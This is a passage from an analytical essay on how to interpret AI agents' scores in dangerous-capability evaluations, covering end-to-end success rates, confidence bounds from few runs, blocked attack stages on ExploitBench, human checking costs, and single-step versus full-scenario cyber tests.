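Readers can discount a low score too much. If the danger is an agent that acts without anyone's help, its end-to-end success rate is the right thing to measure, because an agent that can do 49 of 50 steps still fails if nobody does the other one. The same measure applies when a criminal wants to run thousands of attacks at once and has no time to watch any of them.

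Even then, evaluators would need 299 runs without a success to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds less than 1% of the time. At $85 each, those runs would cost about $25,000 for a single task. A large developer could afford that, but AISI usually makes only ten runs. The result would also hold only for the tested version, tools and budget. For example, Mythos Preview's results on Cooling Tower changed with a new version of the same model.

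A blocked step may also be the one that matters most. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks and gives credit for intermediate stages. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it in 20 of 41 on average. The 32% score therefore greatly overstates Kimi K3's usefulness to someone who needs help with that stage. If the 41 tasks were equally hard, the upper 95% limit on its success rate at that stage would be 7%, a much tighter bound than ten runs of one task can give.

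A person who could do the step that blocks the model might not need the model at all. In that case the model saves an expert some routine work but brings a novice no closer to finishing the task. This is reassuring if the evaluators know which step blocks the model, have tested that step separately, and have reason to think few people can do it. They can't learn any of this from a score of zero on the whole task.

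Many users can't check an agent's work well enough to benefit from its skill at individual steps. People in the oversight experiments caught only about half of the wrong answers, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial rarely finished the whole sequence, with or without a model. An estimate of uplift that assumes a perfect checker therefore exaggerates the danger from novices, though it may be about right for specialists. Anyone making an inability argument should specify which of these groups it covers.

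Checking can also take as long as doing the work. Suppose a person can book the flight alone in 25 minutes, at 30 seconds a step. If checking a step takes 10 seconds and the person redoes the 2.5 steps that the agent gets wrong on average, the booking takes under 10 minutes of their time. If checking a step takes 30 seconds, the booking takes more than 26 minutes, so the agent saves no time. But even slow checking may let someone complete a task they could never have done alone.

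Testing each step separately can also mislead. Irregular built *CyScenarioBench* from complete attack scenarios because models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or deal with the results of their own errors. Irregular argues that single-task tests therefore underestimate operational risk. But these failures suggest that such tests would overestimate the chance that an agent working alone completes the whole task. If a person supplies the plan and cleans up after errors, much of that difficulty goes away, and single-task scores become a better guide to what the person and the model can do together.
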